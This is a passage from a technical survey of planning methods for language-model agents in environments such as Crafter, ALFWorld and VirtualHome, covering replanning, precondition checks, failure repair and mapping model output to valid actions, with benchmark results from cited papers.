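When a plan is updated on a fixed schedule, it may be finished or hopeless long before the next update. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a watch in a safe, and the planner's target was to be holding a watch. The agent reached that target within three actions and completed the task two actions later, with the old target still in its prompt. The old target did no harm because the prompt also included the overall task, but in a longer task the agent could have continued for several more steps with a target it had already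 met.

### Replanning when something changes

Alternatively, a model can replan only when there is a reason to. Paglieri and colleagues prompted models to do this with instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models tended to plan either always or never. They therefore trained an 8B model, first on 1,024 games in which Llama 3.3 70B planned every 2 to 12 steps, then with reinforcement learning in Crafter. It slightly outperformed the 70B model while generating 85% fewer tokens.

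The fairer comparison is with an 8B model that had the same training without plans. It scored 0.298, while the model trained with plans scored 0.387. Planning helped only when the model learned from examples first. When the model went straight to practice without those examples, the version that could plan scored 0.210 and the version that couldn't scored 0.274.

Even the trained model's plans were unreliable. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, classified 20% of them as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as dropped for a good reason, such as a monster appearing. The agent neither completed the remaining 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

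AgentKit does get GPT-4 models to replan only when needed through prompting. Its prompt replaces the general instruction with seven yes-or-no questions, including whether anything unexpected happened, whether the player made a mistake, and whether the top sub-goal meets its completion test. The planner writes new sub-goals only if the answers show that they are needed. A precise completion test helps here because "is the agent holding two wood?" is much easier to answer than "is a new plan necessary?" This saves a limited amount of computation, though, since the model still has to review the situation at every step to answer the questions.

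DEPS replans only when the controller fails. A program then describes the situation in words, and the language model identifies the missing requirement (such as an iron pickaxe or a third plank) and rewrites the plan. This requires few model calls and gives the model a definite problem to solve. But an agent with 4/9 health may need to replan before the controller fails, so in a dangerous environment it makes sense to add a second trigger, such as a drop in health or a new zombie in view.

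### Sub-goals from a graph of dependencies

A model may choose a sub-goal that sounds right but can't work in the game, however often it plans. SGA-ACR is designed to address this problem. Before training starts, DeepSeek-V3 extracts a graph of sub-goals, with their preconditions and effects, from Hafner's paper and part of Crafter's code. An AND link in the graph means the agent needs every prerequisite, such as both collected wood and a placed table for a wood sword, while an OR link means any one prerequisite is enough.

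During play, a small model, Qwen3-8B, uses the graph in three roles. As proposer, it writes several candidate plans. As critic, it ranks them and decides whether the best one needs changes. As refiner, it makes any changes needed. The final plan has three sub-goals. A trained agent chooses the actions and earns a small extra reward the first time it achieves each sub-goal in a plan. Qwen3-8B plans again after a fixed interval, or sooner if the agent achieves all three sub-goals.

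After a million training steps, the full system scored 17.6% on Crafter. The score fell to 14.8% without the graph and to 13.1% without any information about the game. Replacing the structured information with ordinary text gave 15.8%, so some of the benefit seems to come from the structure as well as the facts. That last comparison is rather weak, because the standard deviations are between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

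The critic mattered at least as much as the graph. Without the critic, the score fell to 13.9%, which fits the paper's explanation that a model checking its own plans is overconfident. The score also fell slightly, to 16.7%, when the refiner rewrote every plan, including those the critic had approved.

These scores measure how well the agent played, not how many impossible sub-goals the planner proposed, so they are indirect evidence that the graph fixes the mismatch. The graph also covers only general dependencies. It can rule out making a pickaxe before the agent has a table, but it can't show that the table is five steps away or that a zombie is in between.

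A graph can also wrongly present good advice as a requirement. One of the OR links makes a wood or stone sword a prerequisite for defeating a zombie, whereas AgentKit's manual correctly lists no requirement. A planner that followed the link strictly would never have an unarmed agent fight a zombie, even one beside it.

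## Checking preconditions and repairing refused actions

The planner has to find out whether an action's preconditions hold in the current state. The model can compare them with the state description, a program can test them against a formal record of the state, or the agent can try the action and see whether the environment refuses it.

| Checker | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
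| The model | The state and the requirements in its prompt, and usually an extra call | It misreads a fact, misapplies a rule or invents one |
| A program | Preconditions in formal notation, and a state record in the same terms that stays up to date | It repeats any error in the rules or the record |
| The environment | A way to notice that the action failed, and preferably the reason | The attempt costs a step and may break something |

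The model's check takes the least preparation. The program gives the same answer every time, but someone has to supply its rules. The environment's refusals reflect the true state, so they are the most reliable of the three, though a robot that tests whether a glass fits on a shelf may drop the glass. Many systems combine them, typically using a program or the environment to detect the problem and the model to propose a repair.

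### A structured check in Crafter

In the constructed Crafter example, the agent has one wood and faces a tree, with grass just to its east and a table five steps east. A structured check has the model write out the evidence for each action before it gives a verdict. With the exact rules from the game's code, four of the rows would look like this:

| Action | Requirement | Relevant observation | Reasoning | Allowed? |
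|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make Wood Pickaxe | 1 wood; table within one cell | 1 wood; table 5 steps east | Enough wood, but the table is too far away | No |
| Place Table | 2 wood; facing empty grass, sand or path | 1 wood; facing a tree | One wood short, and the tree is in the way | No |
| Do | Facing something the agent can collect or use | Facing a tree | Wood needs no tool | Yes |
| Move South | Walkable cell to the south with nothing on it | Nothing about that cell | The observation doesn't settle it | Unknown |

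An action is allowed if all its requirements hold, and not allowed if any of them fails. If none fails but at least one is unsettled, the answer is "unknown".

The model should check every requirement, even after one has failed. Place Table fails here because the agent has too little wood and is facing the tree. If the model stopped checking at the missing wood, the agent would collect a second piece and fail again because it would still be facing the tree.

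The model gives its verdict last because it generates text in order, so any reasoning it writes after a "yes" can't inform that answer.

### How the model's check goes wrong

A fact may be missing from the description, as with Move South. If the prompt accepts only yes or no, the model has to guess, and it may assume there is grass to the south because there is grass to the east. Allowing "unknown" as an answer removes the need to guess, but the planner still has to decide whether to try the action, which depends on what would happen if it failed. If the cell to the south is water, the agent stays where it is and loses one step, but if it is lava, the agent dies.

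A vague rule, such as the "nearby table" in AgentKit's manual, can allow a bad action even when the description is complete. The structured format doesn't prevent this, but it puts the distance next to the requirement, so a reader or a second program can spot the mismatch.

The model may also approve what it already prefers. In SPRING, the prompt for the check contains the model's own list of five actions with their priorities, so GPT-4 has already ranked Make Wood Pickaxe first when it checks that action. It could then easily write that the table is in view and crafting is therefore possible. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in Crafter, but there is indirect evidence that models judge their own plans poorly. In the subgoal-graph system from the previous section, removing the separate critic lowered the score by almost four points. A simple precaution is to leave the ranking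 out of the check's prompt, so that the model sees only the action, its requirements and the state.

### ProRAC: updating the state one action at a time

Checking a plan of several steps is harder, because the preconditions of the tenth action depend on what the first nine have changed. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, split this job into many small model calls:

1. The model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from a text.
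2. For each action, one call checks whether all its preconditions hold in the current state.
3. Another call applies the action and writes out the new state of every object.
4. After the last action, the model compares the question with the final state.

The prompt for each check contains the rules in plain English, two worked examples, and an instruction to give the analysis before the verdict. The checks do not use a formal solver.

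Wu and Liu tested this on ActionReasoningBench, a set of questions about simple planning worlds, such as one in which trucks move crates between depots. One type of question asks whether a planned sequence of up to 19 actions can be executed. The figures below show accuracy on these questions as unweighted averages over the benchmark's seven worlds. The middle column shows results when the model followed a similar procedure within a single answer, guided by two worked examples.

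| Model | Question alone | Worked examples, one answer | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 92% | 95% |

Separate calls helped all three models on average, but in the depots world all three did worse with ProRAC than when they simply answered the question. GPT-4o-mini often did worse on related questions too. Its accuracy on questions about the effects of actions fell from 58% to 44% in the depots world and from 85% to 60% in another.

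Errors can also build up. A model that updates the state correctly 99% of the time will have a fully correct state after 19 actions only about 83% of the time. ProRAC can answer correctly more often than that, because many mistakes concern objects that the question doesn't mention.

Wu and Liu also corrected labelling errors in the benchmark after reading the answers of ProRAC and the other methods. The example they publish is clearly mislabelled, because the sequence has a hoist put down a crate it isn't holding. But correcting labels this way could favour whichever method's answers prompted the recheck.

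The wrong answers fall into a few types. Sometimes the model changed the state of an object that the action didn't touch, or left a touched object as it was. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, such as a lower block becoming free when the block on top of it moves to the table. It also ignored the rules in its prompt, either by failing to see that the preconditions held or by adding preconditions of its own. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding them, so a small model's check can block good actions as well as approve bad ones.

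An agent that gets a full observation after each action can skip most step-by-step prediction of the state, since the environment has already updated it. Prediction is useful for testing a plan before running it and for tracking things that are out of view.

### Telling the model why an action failed

When the environment refuses an action, the simplest response is to try the model's next-best suggestion. But that suggestion comes from the same reasoning as the failed one, and the candidates may not include the missing step.

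Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, put the failure into the prompt instead. Their planner writes one step at a time in free text, and a second model matches each step to the closest listed action. Before the action runs, a program tests its preconditions. If one fails, the next prompt contains the task, the steps so far, an error message and the words "A correct step would be to". In one example, a plan for organising a pantry skips from walking to the cereal to putting it in the pantry. The error message is "I am not holding cereal", and the model supplies the missing step, grabbing the cereal. The prompt never includes the action list or the rules, so the model has to infer from the message what the environment requires.

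Raman and colleagues compared error messages with three levels of detail. The message was only "Task Failed", or it included the failed action, or it included both the action and the unmet precondition. They also tried adding three examples of errors with their corrections. They compared these prompts with resampling, which tries the model's other candidates in order of score until one is executable, and ends the plan if none is. They used OpenAI's davinci-instruct models, from the GPT-3 generation. The tests covered 100 tasks in each of seven VirtualHome scenes, and six tasks in each of two rooms with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. "Correct" is the share of human raters' votes that a plan achieves its task.

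| What the model gets after a refusal | VirtualHome: plans that ran | VirtualHome: correct | Robot: plans that ran | Robot: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 76.4% | 38.9% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| The failed action | 97.9% | 42.2% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| The action and the cause | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| The action, the cause and three examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |

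In VirtualHome, almost all of the gain in executability came from telling the model that something had failed. Stating the cause added less than a point, and it seems to have added little to correctness either. The VirtualHome correctness figures all correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 270, which would mean "Task Failed" got 111 votes and the message with the cause got 115. Adding the three examples brought the count to 127.

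Knowing why an action failed mattered more on the robot, perhaps because a one-armed robot fails in ways that are harder to guess. When Spot had to pick up a drink while holding a cap, it first learned that its hand was full, then that it was too far from the door to hang up the cap, so it walked to the door. There were only 12 robot runs, and the raters' agreement on the best plans was barely above chance, so the exact percentages mean little.

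In VirtualHome, prompts with error messages also needed only about one further attempt per plan, compared with 7.7 for resampling. Resampling resolved 202 precondition errors and left 5,168 unresolved, where "resolved" means that the plan got at least one step further before the next error. Prompting with the cause of the error and examples resolved 396 and left 225 unresolved.

Raman and colleagues' best variant, which changes the formula for matching free text to listed actions, reached 49.6% correct in VirtualHome and 50.0% on the robot. They compare it mainly with SayCan, which scores each listed action by how likely the model is to propose it and how likely it is to work. SayCan had access to the simulator's true preconditions, and all its VirtualHome plans ran, but raters accepted only 28.9% of them. Raman and colleagues explain that SayCan could get stuck among possible but unhelpful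 actions because the step that would have removed the obstacle scored too low. So perfect precondition checks are not enough if the planner uses them only to discard actions.

### When the model has to find the cause itself

CAPE's messages come from a program that holds every action's preconditions. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) do without such a program in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*. Their agent works in TEACH, a collection of household tasks in simulated homes, and gets its task from a recorded conversation between two people. When a sub-goal fails, GPT-4o answers up to three questions. It first decides whether the sub-goal matters for the task. If it does, the model checks whether a preceding step is missing, and if none is, whether there is another way to get the same result. If the plan ends without success, a fourth prompt asks what is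 still missing. The model sees the plan, the relevant objects and their states, and whatever the agent is holding.

This raised success from 25% to 36% in homes from the dataset's training portion and from 22% to 31% in new ones. When GPT-4o got the same information in a single prompt and reasoned step by step, it reached 31% and 27%. Leaving out either the question about missing steps or the final review lowered the 36% to 32%.

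The repairs usually didn't work. GPT-4o found missing steps for 93% of the sub-goals it was asked about, but only 14% of the sub-goals handled at that stage later succeeded. Farag and colleagues examined 30 sub-goals that kept failing. The model had misjudged the preconditions in only four. In 16, the agent couldn't find the object, and in the other ten the diagnosis was right but the action still failed, probably because the agent was standing in the wrong place.

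The same pattern holds across all the failures they recorded. The agent couldn't find an object in 41% of them and was poorly positioned in 32%. The classic precondition errors (picking something up with a full hand, putting something down with an empty one, slicing without a knife) together make up only 10%. In this environment, better reasoning about preconditions could fix only a small part of the failures.

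### SDA-Planner: a different repair for each type of error

A refusal can mean that the plan was wrong or that the world was different from what the planner expected. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SDA-PLANNER*, treat the two cases differently. Their system holds a graph of every action's preconditions and effects, which a language model can write, and keeps track of what the executed actions should have changed. When an action fails, a program proceeds as follows:

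1. It checks each precondition against the record. If all of them should hold, the world must differ from the record, and the model plans new steps from the current point.
2. If a precondition fails only because the agent isn't prepared, for example because it isn't near the object, the program inserts the missing step.
3. Otherwise, it searches backwards for the step that spoiled the precondition, and marks the part of the plan from there to just after the failure for rebuilding.
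4. The model suggests corrective actions. The program combines these with the old steps into sequences in which every precondition holds, and the model picks one.
5. The agent undoes what it did since the start of the marked part, as far as possible, and follows the new sequence.

In the paper's example, the agent fails to pick up a tomato at step 7. Its hand is full because it looked for a pan at step 2 and picked it up at step 3. The program marks steps 2 to 8 for rebuilding. The agent closes the fridge, puts down the pan and starts again from there.

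CAPE would repair the same failure at the point where it occurs, probably by having the agent put the pan down. This repair is shorter, but later steps may require the agent to be holding the pan.

Shen and colleagues ran their system on ALFRED, the visual household benchmark behind ALFWorld, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Planner | What it does after a failure | Success | Goal conditions met | Corrections per task |
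|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Planner | Plans again from the current step | 35.7% | 46.1% | 3.6 |
| Tree Planner | Switches to another branch of a ready-made tree of plans | 36.5% | 44.1% | not given |
| Global Planner | Writes a new plan and starts over | 39.3% | 47.0% | 2.2 |
| SDA-Planner | Repairs by type of error | 41.3% | 50.9% | 3.1 |

The lead over starting from scratch is only two points and comes from a single run. But the comparison favors the Global Planner, because Shen and colleagues reset the home by hand each time it started over, which would be impossible in a real kitchen.

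They also tested something close to CAPE's approach by giving the model the violated preconditions and letting it rewrite the marked part without the program's search. Success and goal completion both fell. A model that knows which rule it broke can still break another in the repair. A program that tests every step prevents this, as long as its rules are correct.

The agent can undo some steps, such as picking up a pan, but not others, such as slicing bread. If a step can't be undone, the system keeps its result and skips the step when it comes up in the new plan.

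### ADAPT: objects that the agent can't use yet

Every repair described so far starts from a refusal or an error message. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where neither the instruction nor the action's usual rules cover the problem. Its benchmark, DynAfford, takes household tasks like those in ALFRED and makes some of the objects unusable at the start. A microwave may already be in use, a pan or plate may have something in it, or a cloth may be dirty. The instruction and success conditions stay the same. For "put cloth into the drawer", the cloth must always end up clean and in the drawer, although the instruction doesn't mention cleaning. The agent sees only camera images.

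ADAPT is an add-on that runs just before the agent acts on a type of object that can be unusable. A vision-language model compares the current view with two reference pictures, one of a usable object and one of an unusable one. If the object looks unusable, a language model proposes a remedy, such as waiting or washing a cloth, and the agent then returns to the action it postponed.

Chen and colleagues added this to two existing agents, FILM and CAPEAM. In homes the agents had not seen, FILM's success rate rose from 9.3% to 16.2% and CAPEAM's from 19.4% to 21.1%. They used a small open vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they had trained on labelled pictures from the benchmark. When they replaced it with GPT-4o, CAPEAM's success rate was slightly lower in new homes (20.9%), and in familiar homes it fell below CAPEAM's rate without any add-on (8.9% against 9.3%).

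Chen and colleagues also compared ADAPT with a simple rule that reads the simulator's true state. On tasks with unusable objects, CAPEAM succeeded 6% of the time alone, 28% with ADAPT and 46% with the rule. The gap between ADAPT and the rule comes from misreading the picture, which fits what Onishchenko and colleagues found when they gave LookPlanGraph perfect object reports. CAPEAM's three success rates match 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65 tasks, so they probably come from a small part of the test set. Tasks with unusable objects make up half of those in new homes, so if ADAPT had helped as much on all of them, CAPEAM's overall gain would have been about ten points instead of two.

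### Repeated-action loops

An agent that ignores the reason for a refusal may try the same action over and over. Chen and colleagues describe a task in which CAPEAM had to microwave an egg while the microwave was in use. CAPEAM kept trying actions that couldn't work and failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited until the microwave was free and finished in 206 steps.

Planners without memory, such as SPRING, are especially prone to such loops because a refused action usually doesn't change the description, so the next prompt is the same.

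Adding "the last action failed" to the prompt often helps, but a program can enforce the rule more reliably:

1. Record the refused action together with the facts that its preconditions depend on.
2. Allow one retry if the agent's movements are unreliable, since a gripper may simply have slipped.
3. After that, block the action until one of the recorded facts changes.
4. If the obstacle will go away without help, as with a busy microwave, wait and check again, up to a limit.
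5. If the sub-goal keeps failing, replace it or move on.

The third rule has to include the condition about changed facts. An agent that may never again try "grab milk" because the fridge was closed the first time will never get the milk. (The planner can apply the block by removing the action from the allowed answers, which the next section covers.)

Sometimes an agent does best to skip a failed sub-goal. TEACH ends a game after 30 failed actions, so an agent that keeps trying to clean a mug that is already clean can lose the whole task. Farag and colleagues' first question lets the agent skip a failed sub-goal that doesn't matter. With this question, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 8% to 6%, and overall success was about three points higher. GPT-4o called 66% of the failed sub-goals important, while Llama 3.1 8B called 42% important and Qwen2.5-7B only 25%. All three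 were judging plans that GPT-4o had written, so GPT-4o's higher figure may reflect a bias toward its own plans.

Counting refusals misses some loops. For example, an agent can repeatedly pick up a cup and put it down without having any action refused. To catch this, a program has to count how often the agent returns to the same state.

### SIMMER: plans that run and spoil the goal

Suppose an agent slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts lettuce for a salad on the same unwashed board. The environment refuses none of these actions. A program or model that checks the usual preconditions would approve them too, because the knife is in the agent's hand and the lettuce is on the board. But the salad is now unsafe to eat, and no later action can make it safe.

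*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark for such latent failures. It has 77 kitchen actions, 262 objects and 100 cooking tasks, which take 26.6 actions on average. A program first goes through each plan's steps, records every unmet precondition as an immediate failure, and tracks properties that ordinary simulators leave out, such as contamination that spreads by contact. At the end, it checks for contaminated, unwashed or uncooked food and for appliances that are still on, and records these as latent failures. If nothing could have repaired the damage, the failure also counts as irreversible. Forgetting the salt in a soup is latent but reversible, because the agent can add it later.

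The prompt gave each model the full list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and all the objects with their states. Each model then wrote the whole plan without feedback from the environment.

Even so, at least 83% of each model's plans contained a failure. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures, even though it made far fewer immediate errors than the open models.

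The most common immediate failure was forgetting the agent's physical limits, for example by trying to grab an egg while already holding a bowl. The three types of latent failure were losing track of contamination, leaving out steps that recipes take for granted, and neglecting tasks that remain after the meal is ready, such as turning off the stove. Some of the benchmark's rules are debatable, such as requiring the agent to wash eggs before cracking them, but leaving the stove on is clearly a fault.

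### Self-review and foresight

Lu and colleagues tried two prompts that might prevent these failures without any help from the environment.

In self-review, the model writes a plan as before, then receives it back with a checklist covering errors in tracking the state, unmet preconditions, food safety, appliances left on and missing steps. It then corrects the plan once.

Lu and colleagues use the term counterfactual foresight for having the model check each step before committing to it. Following the prompt, the model determines where the agent is and what it is holding, whether the preconditions are met, what the action will change, whether it creates a hidden hazard, and whether everything is in a safe state at the end. If a check fails, the model changes the step.

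The table gives the percentage of each model's 100 plans that contained any failure, and the percentage that contained a latent one.

| Model | Any: plain prompt | Any: self-review | Any: foresight | Latent: plain prompt | Latent: self-review | Latent: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 65 | 46 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 56 | 48 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 73 | 76 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
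| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 74 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

The foresight prompt roughly halved the share of faulty plans for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, GPT-5.4's plan without this prompt included touching the bread with unwashed hands after handling raw bacon, and it omitted turning the stove off. With the prompt, its plan put the bread and cheese steps before the bacon and included turning the stove off.

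For these two models, though, self-review did about as well as foresight against latent failures, and slightly fewer plans had one after self-review than with foresight. Foresight did better on immediate failures. Claude averaged 2.6 of these per plan with the plain prompt, 1.9 after self-review and 0.5 with foresight. This makes sense if the model loses track of the state while it writes. Foresight makes it restate the facts just before it needs them, while in self-review it has to reconstruct them from a long list of steps.

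Weaker models gained little from reviewing their own plans, and sometimes made them worse. After self-review, total failures per plan rose from 6.5 to 7.1 for DeepSeek and from 6.5 to 6.8 for Llama. A model that can't track the state while planning probably can't do so while reviewing.

Some of the improvement may not come from the prompts. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude could reason at length only in the foresight runs. These two models also improved the most. DeepSeek gives a cleaner comparison because its settings stayed the same. The foresight prompt cut its immediate failures by 66% and its latent failures by 26%.

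A further test on GPT-5.4 suggests that the wording of the prompt matters too. With only the questions about the state, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, while latent failures stayed at 1.1. With only the questions about safety, latent failures halved and immediate failures fell slightly, to 1.57. Extra reasoning alone would probably have reduced both kinds of failure.

Feedback from the environment prevents most immediate failures but not latent ones. When GPT-5.4 planned with ReAct and saw the updated state after each step, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan. Latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and only 10% of plans had no failures, compared with 13% of plans written without feedback. None of the refusals the agent received concerned a dirty board. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions an agent takes while recovering create more chances for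 contamination.

LLM+P, which uses a language model to translate the task into PDDL and a formal planner to look for a solution, did no better. It failed on all 100 tasks before producing a plan.

In principle, a latent failure becomes an ordinary precondition error once someone writes down the rule. If cutting lettuce requires a clean board, any of the three checkers can refuse the step. SIMMER's own program uses rules like this, and its prompts include looser versions. The foresight prompt gives reusing a cutting board after raw meat as an example of a hazard, and the self-review checklist covers washed hands and hot stoves. Both therefore give the model much of what the benchmark checks for. Lu and colleagues did not test hazards that the prompts leave out, and in a new environment someone has to think of those in advance.

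## Turning the model's answer into one executable action

A program has to convert the model's output into exactly one listed action, preferably an executable one. Otherwise, a planner can pick the right action and check its preconditions properly, yet leave the agent doing nothing because the environment doesn't recognise "pick up the milk" as a command. The methods below are ordered from the least to the most constraint on the model.

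| Method | What the model does | Can an invented action reach the environment? | Can a listed action that won't work reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Writes freely, and a program looks for an action name | No, but a default action may take its place | Yes |
| Similarity mapping | Writes freely, and a program finds the listed action closest in meaning | No | Yes |
| Scoring | Gives every listed action a probability | No | Yes, if the estimate of success is wrong |
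| Numbered menu | Picks from the actions that are currently valid | No, if a program checks the answer | Only if the menu is wrong |
| Constrained decoding | Writes while a program blocks some tokens | No | Only if the rules or the state record are wrong |

### Matching names in free text

In SPRING, GPT-4's last answer is free text. A program searches it for one of Crafter's 17 action names and sends Do to the game if it finds none. This default is fairly harmless in Crafter, because Do either works on whatever the agent is facing or achieves nothing. But it hides the error, since the next description presumably reports that the agent chose Do, and GPT-4 gets no feedback that its original answer was unusable.

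Searching the model's answer for an action name can return the wrong action when the answer mentions two. With "Place Table would fail, so Move East", the result depends on which name the program looks for first. "Do" is especially awkward to search for because the same letters occur in "don't" and "down".

A stricter answer format avoids most of this. The ALFWorld prompt in *PEARL* (2026), a training method for agents, has the model reason first and then put one command between a pair of tags. If the tags are missing or the command isn't currently valid, the program sends the model a message instead of the next observation.

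*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for agents, uses the same tags. In its final tests, only 0.5% of the agent's answers broke the format, but 11.8% were well-formed commands that weren't on the list of valid actions, even though every prompt contained that list.

Exact matching can also cause a capable model to fail because of how it phrases its commands. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ALFWorld results for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both models kept writing commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise and got stuck repeating them. ReAct with Qwen3-235B completed 61% of the same tasks.

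### Mapping free text to the nearest listed action

Huang and colleagues made the matching more forgiving by comparing meanings. They used Sentence-RoBERTa, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how close they are. The method works as follows:

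1. Sentence-RoBERTa computes an embedding for each of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows.
2. The planning model writes several versions of the next step.
3. A program scores every pairing of a version â with a listed step a, using C(â, a) + β·P(â). Here C is the cosine similarity, P is the average log probability that the planning model gave the words it wrote, and β is a weight.
4. The listed step with the highest score joins the plan. It also replaces the model's own wording in the prompt, so the next step follows on from something the simulator accepts.
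5. The plan ends if the best score falls below a cutoff, or if more than half of the versions are empty.

They also chose the worked example in each prompt for its similarity to the task. Codex, in the table, is an OpenAI model trained on program code.

| Model | Executability before | Executability after | Judged correct before | Judged correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.79% | 73.05% | 77.86% | 66.13% |
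| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.07% | 78.57% | 64.87% | 54.88% |

Executability rose mainly because every step now used words that the simulator accepts. When Huang and colleagues removed only the mapping, Codex's executability fell to 31.49%. Feeding the corrected steps back into the prompt also mattered, since Codex reached only 55.19% without it. The method didn't reach 100% because similarity ignores the state of the world, so "grab milk" still matches perfectly when the milk is in a closed fridge.

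Correctness fell for two reasons. Sentence-RoBERTa did poorly on compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single listed step covers. Plans also ended too early when VirtualHome had no step close to the one GPT-3 generated. The average length of GPT-3's plans dropped from 9.7 steps to 7.4.

The trade-off may be weaker than it looks. The falls of 10 to 12 points are only slightly larger than one standard error, because ten raters judged the plans. The raters also judged GPT-3's free text without regard to what VirtualHome can simulate. Plans people wrote within VirtualHome's vocabulary scored 70.05% on correctness, so GPT-3's mapped plans came close to what the vocabulary allows. Training can raise both measures. After Huang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on human-written plans, its executability rose from 25.87% to 66.07% and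 its correctness from 49.44% to 64.92%.

### Scoring every listed action

A program can also skip the free text and ask the model how probable each listed action is as the next thing to write. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built the robot system SayCan this way. SayCan chooses the skill π that maximises

p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

where ℓ_π is the name of the skill, i is the instruction together with the skills chosen so far, s is the current state, and c_π means that the skill succeeds. The language model supplies the first factor. The second comes from a separate network that looks at the robot's camera image. Ahn and colleagues trained that network by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is an estimate of the chance of success. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill makes no progress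 at all.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives a higher probability to picking up the sponge, but the robot goes to find one first. Once it has, the chance of successfully picking up the sponge might rise to 0.85 and the language model's probability to 0.80. Their product is 0.68, which makes picking up the sponge the next skill. The *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* project page shows a real case in which the language model favoured "pick up the sponge", but the success estimate changed the choice to "find a sponge".

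Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In a mock kitchen, raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so the planning transferred well, but the physical skills transferred less well.

Much of SayCan's accuracy comes from the success estimate. Scoring skills by the language model's probabilities alone produced correct plans 67% of the time. Mapping the model's free text to the nearest skill, roughly Huang and colleagues' method, reached 74%, so scoring alone was no better than mapping. The estimate helped most on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on what the robot had already done. On those, SayCan's plans were correct 64% of the time, compared with 18% for scoring alone and 36% for mapping.

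Multiplying the two scores can favor a useless skill over a necessary but difficult one. If opening a stiff drawer has a language score of 0.40 and a 0.20 chance of success, its product is 0.08, so SayCan instead chooses "go to the table", which scores 0.095 but achieves nothing. This fits Raman and colleagues' finding that SayCan got stuck among possible but unhelpful actions. Only the success estimate reflects the robot's real situation, because SayCan adds each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not it worked. If the robot drops a sponge, the language model continues as though the robot were still holding it.

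*Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, 2022) extends Huang and colleagues' mapping without training a success estimator. It ranks pairs of actions and objects by a weighted sum of five scores: how probable the step is, how well it matches a listed action, how well its object matches something in the home, how relevant that object is to the plan, and how near it is. With the small model GPT-2 Large, the share of steps that ran before a plan failed rose from 16.4% to 50.8%. Correctness, measured as overlap with the changes that a human-written plan makes to the home, rose from 33.3% to 49.0%. The abstract reports improvements of 310% and 147%, but those are ratios of the new scores to the old, and the actual improvements are 210% and 47%.

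Most of the gain came from matching objects to those in the home, but the matching didn't always find the right object. In one sample plan, the agent picks up pillow 239 and then puts pillow 240 on the bed.

### Picking from a numbered menu

Li, Leung and Shen (2024), in *Towards Goal-oriented Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models*, call Huang and colleagues' approach "select-then-mapping" and the opposite order "constrain-then-select". The simplest way to constrain first is to give the model a list of currently valid actions. The agent in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* had this list in every prompt, but 11.8% of its answers still weren't on it, so a program has to reject invalid answers.

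In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions in a version of VirtualHome that they rebuilt from its documentation. At each step, a program lists and numbers every action whose preconditions hold. The home has about 450 objects, so the list is long, and the program splits it into parts of up to 100 actions. The model picks one action from each part, then chooses one of those picks.

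The model has to give both the number and the text of its choice. If they don't agree in the final round, the program asks again and includes the previous answer. Requiring both helps catch mistakes, because a wrong number on its own would still match a valid action and the error would go unnoticed.

Every plan was executable by construction, but over ten household tasks with 50 attempts each, the agent succeeded only 41% of the time. ProgPrompt, an earlier system that has the model write plans as program code, succeeded 47% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini first wrote a rough plan, which was then included in every prompt as a guide, the agent's success rate rose to 69%. The rough plans alone succeeded only 29% of the time.

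Two of the tasks that went badly show what a valid menu can't fix:

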